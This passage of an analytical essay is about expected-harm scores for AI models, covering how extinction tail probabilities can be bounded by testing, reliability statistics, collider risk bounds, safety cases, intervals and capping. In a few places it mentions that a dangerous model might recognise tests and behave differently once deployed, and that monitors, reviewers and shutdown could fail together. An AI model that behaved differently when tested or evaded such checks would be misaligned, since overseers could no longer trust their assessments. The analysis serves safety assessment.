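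Ignoring the counted deaths would be no better. *Low probability-high consequence considerations in a multiobjective approach to risk management* is about choosing a route to reduce the risk of rare, severe accidents. It warns that minimising only the expected damage of such an accident could lead to poor decisions, and it uses the ordinary expected value as well. A government that looked only at the tail column could approve a model that killed ten times as many people as another, just because its p was a fraction of a percent lower.

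The government might instead reject any model whose tail term is above a limit, then approve whichever remaining model has the fewest counted deaths. With a limit of 9,000, model A fails and model B wins. With a limit of 10,000, both pass and model A wins. The government is therefore still comparing the columns when it chooses the limit.

Carbon regulation has the same difficulty. A rule that costs $40 for each tonne of emissions it prevents would fail a cost-benefit test using any of the three averages for 2010 but pass using the 95th percentile. The group told agencies to consider the full range of values, but it called the $21 average the central one, which gives agencies a natural default when the values lead to different conclusions.

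Kaplan and Garrick would not have objected to still needing an exchange rate between bulk and tail at this stage, because they thought nobody can call a risk acceptable without looking at the alternatives, their costs and their benefits. They suggested showing people the curves for two designs and asking whether the safer one was worth the extra money, rather than having an analyst combine everything into one figure. Reporting bulk and tail in separate columns lets the government choose how to weigh them, instead of leaving that choice to the assessor.

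Many decisions also need only the bulk or only the tail. A developer that wants to reduce bad medical advice can work from the counted deaths, and the team that restricts the model's access to outside computers can work on the tail, without either needing to know how to weigh the two against each other.

### Does the tail column still hold a prior?

Reporting the two figures separately shows readers that the assessors disagree only about the tail term. It adds no evidence about p, so the assessor who put the tail term at 8,000 deaths would still do so, and a second assessor with a prior a thousand times lower would still put it at 8.

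Kaplan and Garrick were more hopeful that people would agree. They accepted that risk depends on the observer, and gave the example of a man who reaches into his mailbox without knowing that someone has put a rattlesnake there. But they held that two rational people with identical information must assign the same probabilities. Their main example was an equipment fault at a power plant, where analysts can build a prior from the records of similar plants. Panels assessing AI have no such records, so they could share everything they know and still start from different priors.

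Defenders of two columns can fairly answer that people can challenge a judgement when they can see it. A score of 9,000 for model B might mean 9,000 counted deaths and no risk of extinction, or 1,000 counted deaths and a p of one in a million. A critic would check the testers' records in the first case and ask the assessor to justify p in the second. Given only the total, the critic wouldn't know which to do. Similarly, outside reviewers could reject particular steps in Anthropic's argument about misalignment because the company had published them.

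The label on a tail term has to be detailed enough for a critic to dispute. "Expert judgement" beside a figure of 8,000 deaths gives little detail. The assessor could instead publish the prior and the likelihood ratio, for example a prior of one in 10,000 and clean tests that reduced the odds by a factor of 100. A critic who started at one in 10 million could then accept the tests and calculate a tail term of 8 deaths. Another critic, who thought a dangerous model could recognise the tests, could keep the assessor's prior but reject the factor of 100, which would give 800,000.

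## Can the tail probability be bounded instead of guessed?

An assessor could publish a limit that p is very unlikely to exceed, instead of estimating p itself. Two people who disagree about extinction might both accept the limit if it follows from test results or well-established science. Engineers have tried to set such limits for the software in aircraft and nuclear plants, and physicists have tried to set one for a particle collider.

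### The rule of three

Suppose again that every simulated year carries the same unknown chance, p, that model A causes an extinction-scale harm, and that the years are independent of one another. Model A then gets through n simulated years without causing the harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor looks for the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

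Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes all n tests, the assessor can give 3/n as an upper limit on p, the probability of failing a test, with 95% confidence and without stating a prior. If p were higher than this, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

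A million clean years therefore limit p to about three in a million. With S at 8 billion deaths, the tail term could still be as high as 24,000 deaths, 240 times the number testers counted for model A. Lowering the limit to 100 deaths would take 240 million clean years, or 24 quintillion messages if people send model A 100 billion a year.

The assessor still has to choose a confidence level, but the choice makes little difference. The limit is 4.6/n at 99% confidence, and even at 99.9% it is 6.9/n, only about 2.3 times the usual limit. By contrast, assessors who choose their own priors can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

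But "confidence" is easy to misread. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence usually describes the testing procedure. It means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior. Nadia's prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, happens to give almost the same figure, so anyone who reads 3/n as a statement about p's probable value is in effect using her prior.

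Putting the limit into the score also changes what the score measures. Suppose that testers run a million clean years on model B but only 100,000 on model A. The limits are three in a million for B and three in 100,000 for A, so the scores are:

Model A: 100 + 240,000 = 240,100

Model B: 1,000 + 24,000 = 25,000

Model A now looks almost ten times as harmful, although it killed a tenth as many people and neither model failed a test, because the ranking reflects the testing budget. This gives developers a reason to test more, which some regulators might welcome. But a rich company could halve its tail term by paying for twice as many simulated years, without making its model any safer.

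### What software engineers found

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait about 114 years.

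AI developers can test more copies of a system at once than aircraft makers can. Butler and Finelli thought that fault-tolerant systems would rarely be cheap enough to test more than ten copies, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a language model as it has computers for. Testing is also feasible for a rarely used system if each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing. But model A handles 100 billion messages a year, or more than 3,000 a second, so simulating a year of its use would take a great many tests.

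They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers removed the first bug to less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

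Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independent versions would produce.

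Further testing might not reveal the problem either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours but share a failure once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate several hundredfold. An AI developer makes the same assumption if it multiplies the failure rates of its automatic monitoring, human reviewers and shutdown procedure as though no single cause could defeat all three.

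Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge of a program, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor has to observe a billion first. A strong prior would shorten the test, but most of the conclusion would then come from the prior. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing begins.

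A developer's record with earlier products provides only limited evidence about the next one. If all n past projects succeeded, and the assessor started with no view of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For a company that has released ten safe AI models, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one fails. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The assumption looks especially doubtful for a model that is much more capable than its predecessors.

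They did not think the targets themselves were absurd. A rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The engineers could have good reasons to demand a level of safety they had no way to demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

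### Using only a few prior beliefs

An assessor may be able to defend only part of a prior. For example, an engineer might be 75% sure that a system meets its design target but have no idea how to distribute the remaining 25%. Conservative Bayesian inference, which a group of software researchers introduced in 2011, requires only the beliefs that the assessor can justify. Its result is the most pessimistic one that any prior consistent with those beliefs would produce.

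*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also by Salako and Zhao, gives the example of a safety system that acts only when something else goes wrong. The assessor is 75% sure that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The requirement is looser, at most once in 10,000. How sure can the assessor be that the system meets the requirement after n tests without failure?

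The worst prior makes good systems as likely as possible to fail the tests, and bad systems as likely as possible to pass. It therefore puts the whole 75% exactly on one in 100,000 and the other 25% just above one in 10,000. After n clean, independent tests, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's belief is:

0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

This probability is 75% before testing, 88% after 10,000 clean tests and 95% after about 20,500. The rule of three would require 30,000 tests for the corresponding 95% confidence bound, so a modest and explicit prior belief reduces the number of tests needed by about a third.

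For model A, the saving is much less useful. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that p is at most one in a billion and wants to be 99% sure that p is below the dominance threshold of one in 80 million. A million clean years raise the lowest possible confidence from 90% to only 90.1%. Reaching 99% would take about 209 million clean years.

The same method can bound the average value of p, which an expected-harm score needs. Before testing, the worst prior for this assessor puts the spare 10% on certain extinction, which gives a tail term of 800 million deaths. A million clean years rule that out. The worst prior now puts the 10% on a p of about one in a million, which is large enough to raise the average noticeably but still has a fair chance of producing a million clean years. This gives a tail term of about 320 deaths. For an assessor who was only 50% sure that p was at most one in a billion,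 it would be about 2,200 deaths.

Those two assessors end up within a factor of seven of each other, much closer than Nadia and Tom after the same tests. But the method still needs some prior beliefs. If the assessor states none, the worst prior puts all its probability on a single high value of p, and no amount of testing can shift it.

### When clean tests lower confidence

Everything so far assumes that the tests are independent. If they are not, a long clean record can be weak evidence that failures are rare. The tests might all be too easy, or the program that checks the results might overlook failures. Every test might also be distinguishable from real use, in which case an AI model could behave differently once deployed.

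Salako and Zhao use a model in which the outcome of one test affects the next. At one extreme, a system either passes all the tests or fails all of them. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then pass the whole series with a probability of almost 0.9999, whether the series had ten tests or ten million.

Suppose that the assessor in their example keeps the 75% belief but also allows a 5% chance that the outcomes are correlated. The worst prior gives this 5% to a system that misses the requirement and passes or fails every test together. The lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs then depends on the number of clean tests as follows:

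| Clean tests | If tests are certainly independent | With a 5% chance of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |

Confidence peaks at about 35,000 tests and then falls, because even a good system should fail occasionally. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests. The bad system with correlated outcomes would almost certainly pass them all, so it better explains such a long record without failures. Salako and Zhao prove that, for any continuous prior, this pessimistic confidence eventually falls towards zero if the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation.

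The result is deliberately severe because it comes from the worst prior that the assessor has not excluded. But if the assessor's 75% belief is that the system has no faults at all, more clean tests never reduce confidence, because a perfect system would also pass every test. In this example, confidence then levels off at about 94%.

Salako and Zhao apply the exception to a nuclear protection system that is simple enough to be free of faults. They don't think it fits self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning. For extinction, the equivalent of a faultless system is a model that can't cause it. This is plausible for a weak model, and Ruth thought it might be true of model A.

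A record with some failures can even justify more confidence than a perfect one, because it shows that the outcomes don't all go the same way. Testers can't wait for an extinction to get this evidence, but they could check whether their tests catch less serious misconduct. However, a model might be much more careful about large offences than small ones.

### Bounds from cosmic rays

Physicists have tried to put an upper bound on the probability of extinction without running any tests of their own. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started work at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter. A strangelet with a negative electric charge might absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth.

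A panel of four physicists, Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, examined the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that they concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that there was no need to delay. Dar and colleagues at the European laboratory CERN analyzed the danger separately.

Both groups also treated cosmic-ray collisions as a very large number of natural tests. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and one another for billions of years, much as particles collide in the collider. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets at all often, the Moon would probably no longer exist and astronomers would see more stars exploding.

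*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reviews the two groups' limits for ten years of running the collider. The main limit from Dar and colleagues was one in 50 million. The panel's limits ranged from one in 50 billion to one in 100,000, depending on what it assumed about how strangelets form and behave.

Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The limit from Dar and colleagues allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the panel's most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000. Both groups at first presented their limits as reassuring enough on their own. An early draft of the panel's report described a "comfortable margin of error" with limits as high as one in 10,000. After Kent objected, the panel withdrew these descriptions and relied on the theoretical arguments.

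Dar and colleagues had also written that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that their limit did not show this. Five hundred million years is 50 million decades, and a risk of one in 50 million per decade would make disaster more likely than not over that time.

His own suggestion was far stricter. From what society already spends on radiation protection, he calculated that a comparable policy would allow a catastrophe risk of at most about one in 10¹⁵ a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. By the rule of three, showing that an AI model met this standard would take three quadrillion years without a catastrophe.

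Kent noted that a limit is not an estimate. The physicists had shown that the risk was no higher than a certain figure, and it could have been zero. His 120 deaths are therefore the most the limit permits, and adding them to an expected-harm score would give an upper limit on the score instead of an expected value. Most physicists would have put the true figure far lower, because the theoretical arguments were strong.

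The limits also depend on assumptions about a substance that nobody has seen. Kent had already pointed this out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). The panel's revised report acknowledged that strangelets with certain unfortunate properties would invalidate all the observational limits.

Precise limits on the probability of extinction can have even less support. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. The scientists had given physical arguments against the reaction, but Kent could not find that figure in their analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that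 Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

AI developers have no natural evidence comparable to the Moon's survival over 4.5 billion years, because advanced AI systems don't occur in nature. Their limits on the tail probability have to come from their own tests or from an argument about what a model can do.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A bound derived from an argument holds only if the argument is sound. During the debate over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below one in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the reasoning was surely higher than that.

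Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. A scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. A reader needs the overall probability:

p = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is unsound, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one in a billion accident.

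Suppose an assessor has an apparently perfect proof that model A can't cause extinction this year. The assessor puts the chance that the proof is wrong at one in 1,000, and the chance of extinction if it is wrong at one in 10,000. The tail probability is then one in 10 million, which leaves 800 expected deaths. Extinction still accounts for most of model A's score of 900.

A one in 1,000 chance of error is probably too low an estimate for the proof. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is presumably higher, although physics may be more reliable than medicine.

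They suggest looking for errors in the general theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. Even simple calculations can go wrong. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though mistakes can kill. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results. Software errors can go unnoticed for years. A fault in the Java programming language's search routine was found only after nine years because it affected only very large lists.

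These doubts combine to lower confidence in the whole argument. If there is a 99.9% chance that the theory behind the proof about model A is adequate, a 99% chance that it is applied correctly and a 99.9% chance that the calculations are right, the argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. If the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 when the argument is unsound, the expected death toll is still about 9,600.

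If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower, because a probability can't be negative. With most other estimates, a mistake could just as well have made the result too high as too low.

Ord and colleagues also reply to the worry that no argument could be good enough by noting that a second argument helps if it can hold even when the first fails. Two independent proofs, each with a one in 1,000 chance of error, would both be wrong only one time in a million, which would reduce the 800 deaths to 0.8. But if the proofs share a premise that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, about 80 deaths remain, no matter how many more proofs rely on it.

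The same reasoning limits the value of testing. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simulated years don't resemble real use, and that p is one in 10,000 in that case. This possibility adds 800 expected deaths to the score, however long the tests run. By the rule of three, 30 million simulated years without a catastrophe would lower the limit from the tests to another 800 deaths. Running 210 million more would lower that limit to 100, but the total would still be 900.

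Assessors also need a prior for what happens if the argument fails. Two assessors can accept the same proof and the same chance of error, but if one puts the probability of extinction after a failure at one in 10 and the other at one in 10,000, the first will calculate 800,000 expected deaths and the second 800.

### Safety cases for AI

Developers of advanced AI are starting to write such arguments down as safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers divide its main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

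Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence such a case deserves. They took part of an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to give cyberattackers significant help. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor would need to be 99.3% confident in every component:

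0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. Barrett and colleagues thought 99.3% confidence would be very hard to justify for claims about uncertain future events, and expected a complete safety case to be harder still.

Even 95% confidence is far too low for the tail term. Suppose a safety case of this size concluded that model A could not cause extinction, and suppose the chance of extinction was one in 10,000 if the case was wrong. A 5% chance of error would then leave 40,000 expected deaths. To reduce expected deaths to 100, the assessor could allow only a one in 8,000 chance that the case was wrong, or about one in 56,000 for each of the seven components. Nobody can tell by inspecting an argument whether its chance of error is one in 1,000 or one in 56,000.

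Barrett and colleagues describe some ways to do better. The developer could support the same claim with several different arguments, so that it would still have support if one failed. People outside the company could look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. The developer could also make a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of a certain amount of damage, and have more confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether any of this can provide the confidence that catastrophic harms require. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for machine-learning safety cases, also describe calculating confidence from separate doubts as a research topic.

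Barrett and colleagues also used language models to simulate the experts who assign a probability to each component. This makes the process easier to repeat and examine. It would not remove the prior, since the models were trained on human writing about AI risk and might share its biases.

### Reporting an interval

Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people still have to work with them when they can't avoid a choice. An assessor can at least show the imprecision by giving p as an interval, from the lowest value that seems defensible to the highest. The score then becomes an interval too:

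lowest H = B + lowest p × S

highest H = B + highest p × S

A million clean years of testing per model is consistent with any p from zero to three in a million. Model A then scores between 100 and 24,100, and model B between 1,000 and 25,000. These intervals overlap almost completely, but the models can still be ranked if they have the same p, because model B is then worse by 900 deaths. Subtracting one interval from the other would hide this difference, because it would compare A's highest p with B's lowest.

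A panel could also use the figures derived earlier from the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians as the ends of its interval. Model A would then score between 110 and 2,100 expected deaths, and model B between 1,010 and 3,000. Both would meet a limit of 10,000 across the whole interval, so a regulator could approve them without deciding which group to believe. Somebody would still have to choose the ends of the interval, and a forecaster whose estimate falls outside it might disagree.

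If the models might have different tail probabilities, the assessor can be sure of their order only when one model's highest possible score is below the other's lowest. Model B scores at least 1,000 even if its p is zero, so model A is certainly less harmful if its tail term can't exceed 900 deaths, that is, if its p is at most one in 8.9 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 27 million clean years for model A and none for model B. That is still a huge number, but it is a ninth of the number needed to show that A's tail term is no larger than its counted deaths.

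Some knowledge of how the models compare would further reduce the number of clean years needed. Suppose the assessor can defend the claim that model A's p is at most 10% higher than model B's, perhaps because the two are versions of the same system. Model A then ranks as less harmful whenever model B's p is below about one in 890,000, and 2.7 million clean years for model B would establish that bound.

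Reporting an interval is also fairer when models have been tested unequally. When model A had a tenth of model B's tests, putting the upper limits into the score made A look almost ten times as harmful. As intervals, the scores are 100 to 240,100 for model A and 1,000 to 25,000 for model B. These intervals show that A might be better or worse than B. A's developer could narrow the model's interval by testing it for longer.

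## Is it a fault that the score reflects a prior?

Tests, proofs and intervals can narrow the tail probabilities an assessor can defend, but somebody still has to choose a value before adding pS to B. One response is to drop the tail term and publish only what testers have counted. Defenders of the single sum reply that dropping the term still involves choosing a value.

### The case for keeping the tail in the sum

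An assessor who omits the tail term gives model A a score of 100, the same as one who sets p at zero. Zero is also a prior, and an extreme one. Suppose a new incident is a thousand times as probable if model A is dangerous as if it is safe. An assessor who started at one in a billion moves to about one in a million, and the tail term rises from 8 deaths to 8,000. An assessor who started at zero stays there, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, which are zero, so no incident could change that assessor's score.

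Refusing to state a probability doesn't help someone who has to act either. Suppose model A would save 5,000 lives a year by improving medical diagnosis, or 4,900 after subtracting its counted deaths. A regulator who wants to minimize expected deaths should approve it only if p is below 4,900 divided by 8 billion, about one in 1.6 million. Whatever the regulator decides, they act as if p were above or below that figure.

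The sum also shows which evidence is worth gathering. If p is one in a million, the 8,000 expected deaths outweigh the 4,900 lives saved, and the regulator rejects model A. Suppose a new test would expose 90% of dangerous models and never fail a safe one. A clean result would lower p to about one in 10 million and the tail term to 800, so the regulator would approve the model. The test would therefore save about 4,100 lives in expectation. A recount of the 100 known deaths would have almost no value, because no plausible correction would change the decision.

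But that value also depends on the prior. An assessor whose prior is one in a billion would approve model A without the test, and for that assessor the test would be worth only about 7 lives. Two assessors can therefore agree about how well the test works and still disagree about whether to pay for it.

Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* also gives a general argument for following expected values even when they depend on unlikely events. Zhao treats each decision as part of a longer series and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This preference, Zhao argues, should guide the individual choices.

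Much of this argument's appeal is that good and bad luck tend to even out over a long series, but they would not for extinction. If regulators approved a thousand models, each with a p of one in a million, there would be a 99.9% chance of no extinction and a 0.1% chance of an extinction that ended the series. Someone can still choose to minimise expected deaths, but not because the actual average will eventually match the expected one.

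### Measurement or forecast?

If two nurses take a patient's temperature and get 37°C and 41°C, one of the thermometers is probably broken. But two competent doctors can read the same scans and give the patient different odds of surviving for five years, because the odds are a forecast rather than a measurement. Anyone who hears the odds would therefore want to know which doctor gave them.

An expected-harm score combines B, which testers measure with some judgement about which deaths a model caused, and p, which the assessor forecasts. If two competent assessors study the same evidence about model A, and one puts p at one in a thousand and the other at one in a million, their scores are 8,000,100 and 8,100, nearly a thousandfold apart. Each score therefore describes both the model and the person who assessed it.

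A forecast that reflects a prior can still be useful. Hospitals use survival forecasts, which researchers can compare with what happened to thousands of patients. Forecasters of extinction have no such record, so an outsider has little basis for deciding which assessor to believe. The objection to the score is that "8,100 expected deaths" looks like a property of the model, as temperature is of a patient, when it also reflects the assessor's prior.

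How much this matters depends on what people do with the score. A ranking of two models is reliable if one panel scores both and gives them the same p, because the tail terms cancel. It is unreliable if each developer appoints its own panel. If model A's panel sets p at one in a million and model B's panel sets it at one in a billion, the scores are 8,100 and 1,008, so model A looks about eight times as harmful even though it caused a tenth as many deaths.

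Two assessors with the same evidence may still rank models in opposite orders. Suppose they agree on every test result and agree that model A is twice as likely as model B to cause extinction. The first puts model B's p at one in a million, so model A scores 16,100 and model B scores 9,000. The second puts it at one in a billion, so model A scores 116 and model B scores 1,008.

Tracking one model over time works better, provided that the same assessor or panel scores it throughout. If new evidence triples the odds of danger, it triples the tail term for anyone who accepts the evidence, whatever their prior, so different readers can agree on the ratio between successive tail terms. The total score nearly triples only if extinction already made up almost all of it.

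The objection is strongest against a fixed limit on release, because the prior alone can determine whether a model passes. A developer that chooses its own assessors can therefore look for a panel with a low prior. Discarding the forecast wouldn't solve the problem, because the regulator would still need some value of p. The regulator could choose the panel itself, or write a value of p into the rule and say what evidence would change it. The limit would then rest on an official judgement that the public could challenge.

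### Ignoring small probabilities

If the trouble comes from tiny probabilities, an assessor could ignore them. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 as a solution to the St Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize that doubles with every flip. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who followed expected value would pay any price to play, although half of all games end at the first flip with the smallest prize. Monton points out that people who follow expected value in such games will probably end up poor for no good reason.

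The method needs a probability threshold. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Applied to extinction, that threshold would let an assessor ignore up to 800,000 expected deaths. Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, which would remove at most 0.000004 deaths from the score. To remove a dominant tail term from model A's score, the threshold has to be above one in 80 million, about 25 million times Monton's. Monton also thinks that people may choose their own thresholds, so assessors could disagree about the threshold too.

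A threshold can also widen the disagreement between assessors. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and two assessors put p at 0.9 and 1.1 in a million. Without the threshold, they score model A at 7,300 and 8,900. With it, the first assessor's score falls to 100 and the second's stays at 8,900.

Another consequence, which Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory*, is that someone who gives a possibility zero probability will not take any bet on it. Precautions are such bets. A developer who lowered a model's p from one in 2 million to one in 2 billion would prevent nearly 4,000 expected deaths, but would get no credit from an assessor who ignored probabilities below one in a million.

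The hardest problem is deciding what counts as one possibility. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some very large number. If the top prize is $2 million, the average payout is about $1 million, and the worst result is losing a dollar. Yet each result has a chance of only about one in 2 million, so someone who ignored every outcome with a chance below one in a million would have nothing left on which to base a decision.

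Extinction can disappear from a score in the same way. Suppose that p is 4 in a million and the threshold is one in a million. If the assessor treats extinction as a single outcome, it adds 32,000 deaths to the score. If the assessor splits it into eight equally likely ways it could happen, each has a probability of one in 2 million, and all eight drop out. The counted deaths can drop out too. If a billion people use model A, each has a one in 10 million chance of being among the 100 who die. An assessor who treated each user's death as a separate outcome would give the model a score of zero.

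Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the usual version of this method "fatally flawed" for such reasons and describe a better one, tail discounting. The assessor ranks all the outcomes from worst to best, then sets aside the extreme ones at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, using them only to break ties. Since every route to extinction falls at the same end of the ranking, dividing extinction into eight routes no longer makes a difference.

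If assessors treat tail probabilities below a threshold as zero, dividing the risk among models can hide it. The AI experts' median probability for extinction by 2030 was one in 5,000, which gave one hypothetical model a tail probability of about one in 4 million for one year. With a threshold of one in a million, every such model would have a tail term of zero, although the experts' figure for all AI systems together is 200 times the threshold. The risk would go unreported even if every assessor followed the rule correctly.

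Tail discounting also violates Independence, the principle that if you prefer one option to another, you should also prefer a one in three chance of the first to a one in three chance of the second, all else being equal. Suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives but has a 2 in a million chance of causing extinction. A regulator with a threshold of one in a million would block it. If a die roll gave the release a one in three chance of going ahead, the overall probability of extinction would be about 0.67 in a million. The regulator would ignore that risk and prefer the gamble to a ban.

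The regulator knows that it will want to block the model after all if the die favours release, because the risk will then return to 2 in a million. It would therefore pay now for a binding promise not to interfere, although it could get the same result free by not interfering later. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) considers several ways to escape such traps and concludes that the money pump for Independence makes discounting much less plausible.

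According to Cibinel (2023), any precise way of ignoring outcomes below a threshold, including tail discounting, leads either to the extreme verdicts it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Circular preferences would be useless for rating AI models, since an assessor could find model A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a more modest defence: when evidence is too coarse to fix a tiny probability, there is sometimes good reason to round it down to zero. This suits the tail probability better than Monton's argument does, because assessors can't distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But evidence too coarse to separate those values doesn't favour zero over either. Rounding to zero may be harmless when little is at stake, but the error can be large once the probability is multiplied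 by 8 billion lives.

### Capping severity

An assessor can also shrink the tail term by limiting S, as the bounded scales of the published misuse metrics already do. Suppose a rule says that no single event can count for more than one million deaths. Extinction then adds 1,000,000 × p to each score instead of 8,000,000,000 × p:

| Tail probability | Model A, no cap | Model A, with cap | Model B, with cap |
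|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 108 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 8,100 | 101 | 1,001 |
| One in a thousand | 8,000,100 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The cap raises the probability at which extinction outweighs model A's counted deaths from one in 80 million to one in 10,000. To reverse the ranking, model A's p would have to exceed model B's by about 9 in 10,000, instead of 1.1 in 10 million. If three assessors choose the three values of p in the table, the models account for 52% of the variation in the log scores and the assessors for 37%, compared with 0.8% and 97.7% without the cap.

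The cap greatly improves agreement because it ignores every death beyond the first million, so killing all 8 billion people counts as no worse than killing one million. A model with a 2 in a million chance of killing a million people gets a capped score of 2, while a model with a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone gets a score of 1. The second model ranks as safer, although its expected death toll is 8,000 and the first model's is 2. A developer would also get no credit for a safeguard that turned a possible extinction into a disaster with 10 million deaths.

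The cap also brings back the problem of dividing harm into events. One pandemic that kills 8 million people counts for a million deaths, but eight pandemics that kill a million each count for 8 million. If a disease arrived in eight waves, somebody would have to decide how many events to count.

A gentler method is to compress severity instead of cutting it off. If the assessor counts each event as the square root of its deaths, extinction counts for about 89,000 and a disaster that kills a million people counts for 1,000. This makes extinction 89 times worse instead of 8,000 times. But a disaster that kills 10,000 people counts for only 100, less than 101 deaths in separate accidents, so a system would get a better score by letting the 10,000 die to save the 101.

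Beckstead and Thomas doubt in particular that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because many came before it. They also note that someone could explain such a limit by extreme risk seeking, a willingness to gamble when the possible losses are very large. Most people who want to adjust an expected-harm score want to make it more risk averse, as the US officials did when they added a tail figure to the cost of carbon.

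A cap has one practical advantage over a prior. A regulator can set it once, in public, for every model and every panel. Two assessors who disagree a thousandfold about p could both apply it, and nobody could lower a model's score by appointing different assessors. But a cap replaces a disputed forecast with a disputed value judgement, which the public might reject if the regulator stated it plainly.

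### Pascal's Mugging and a fixed number of deaths

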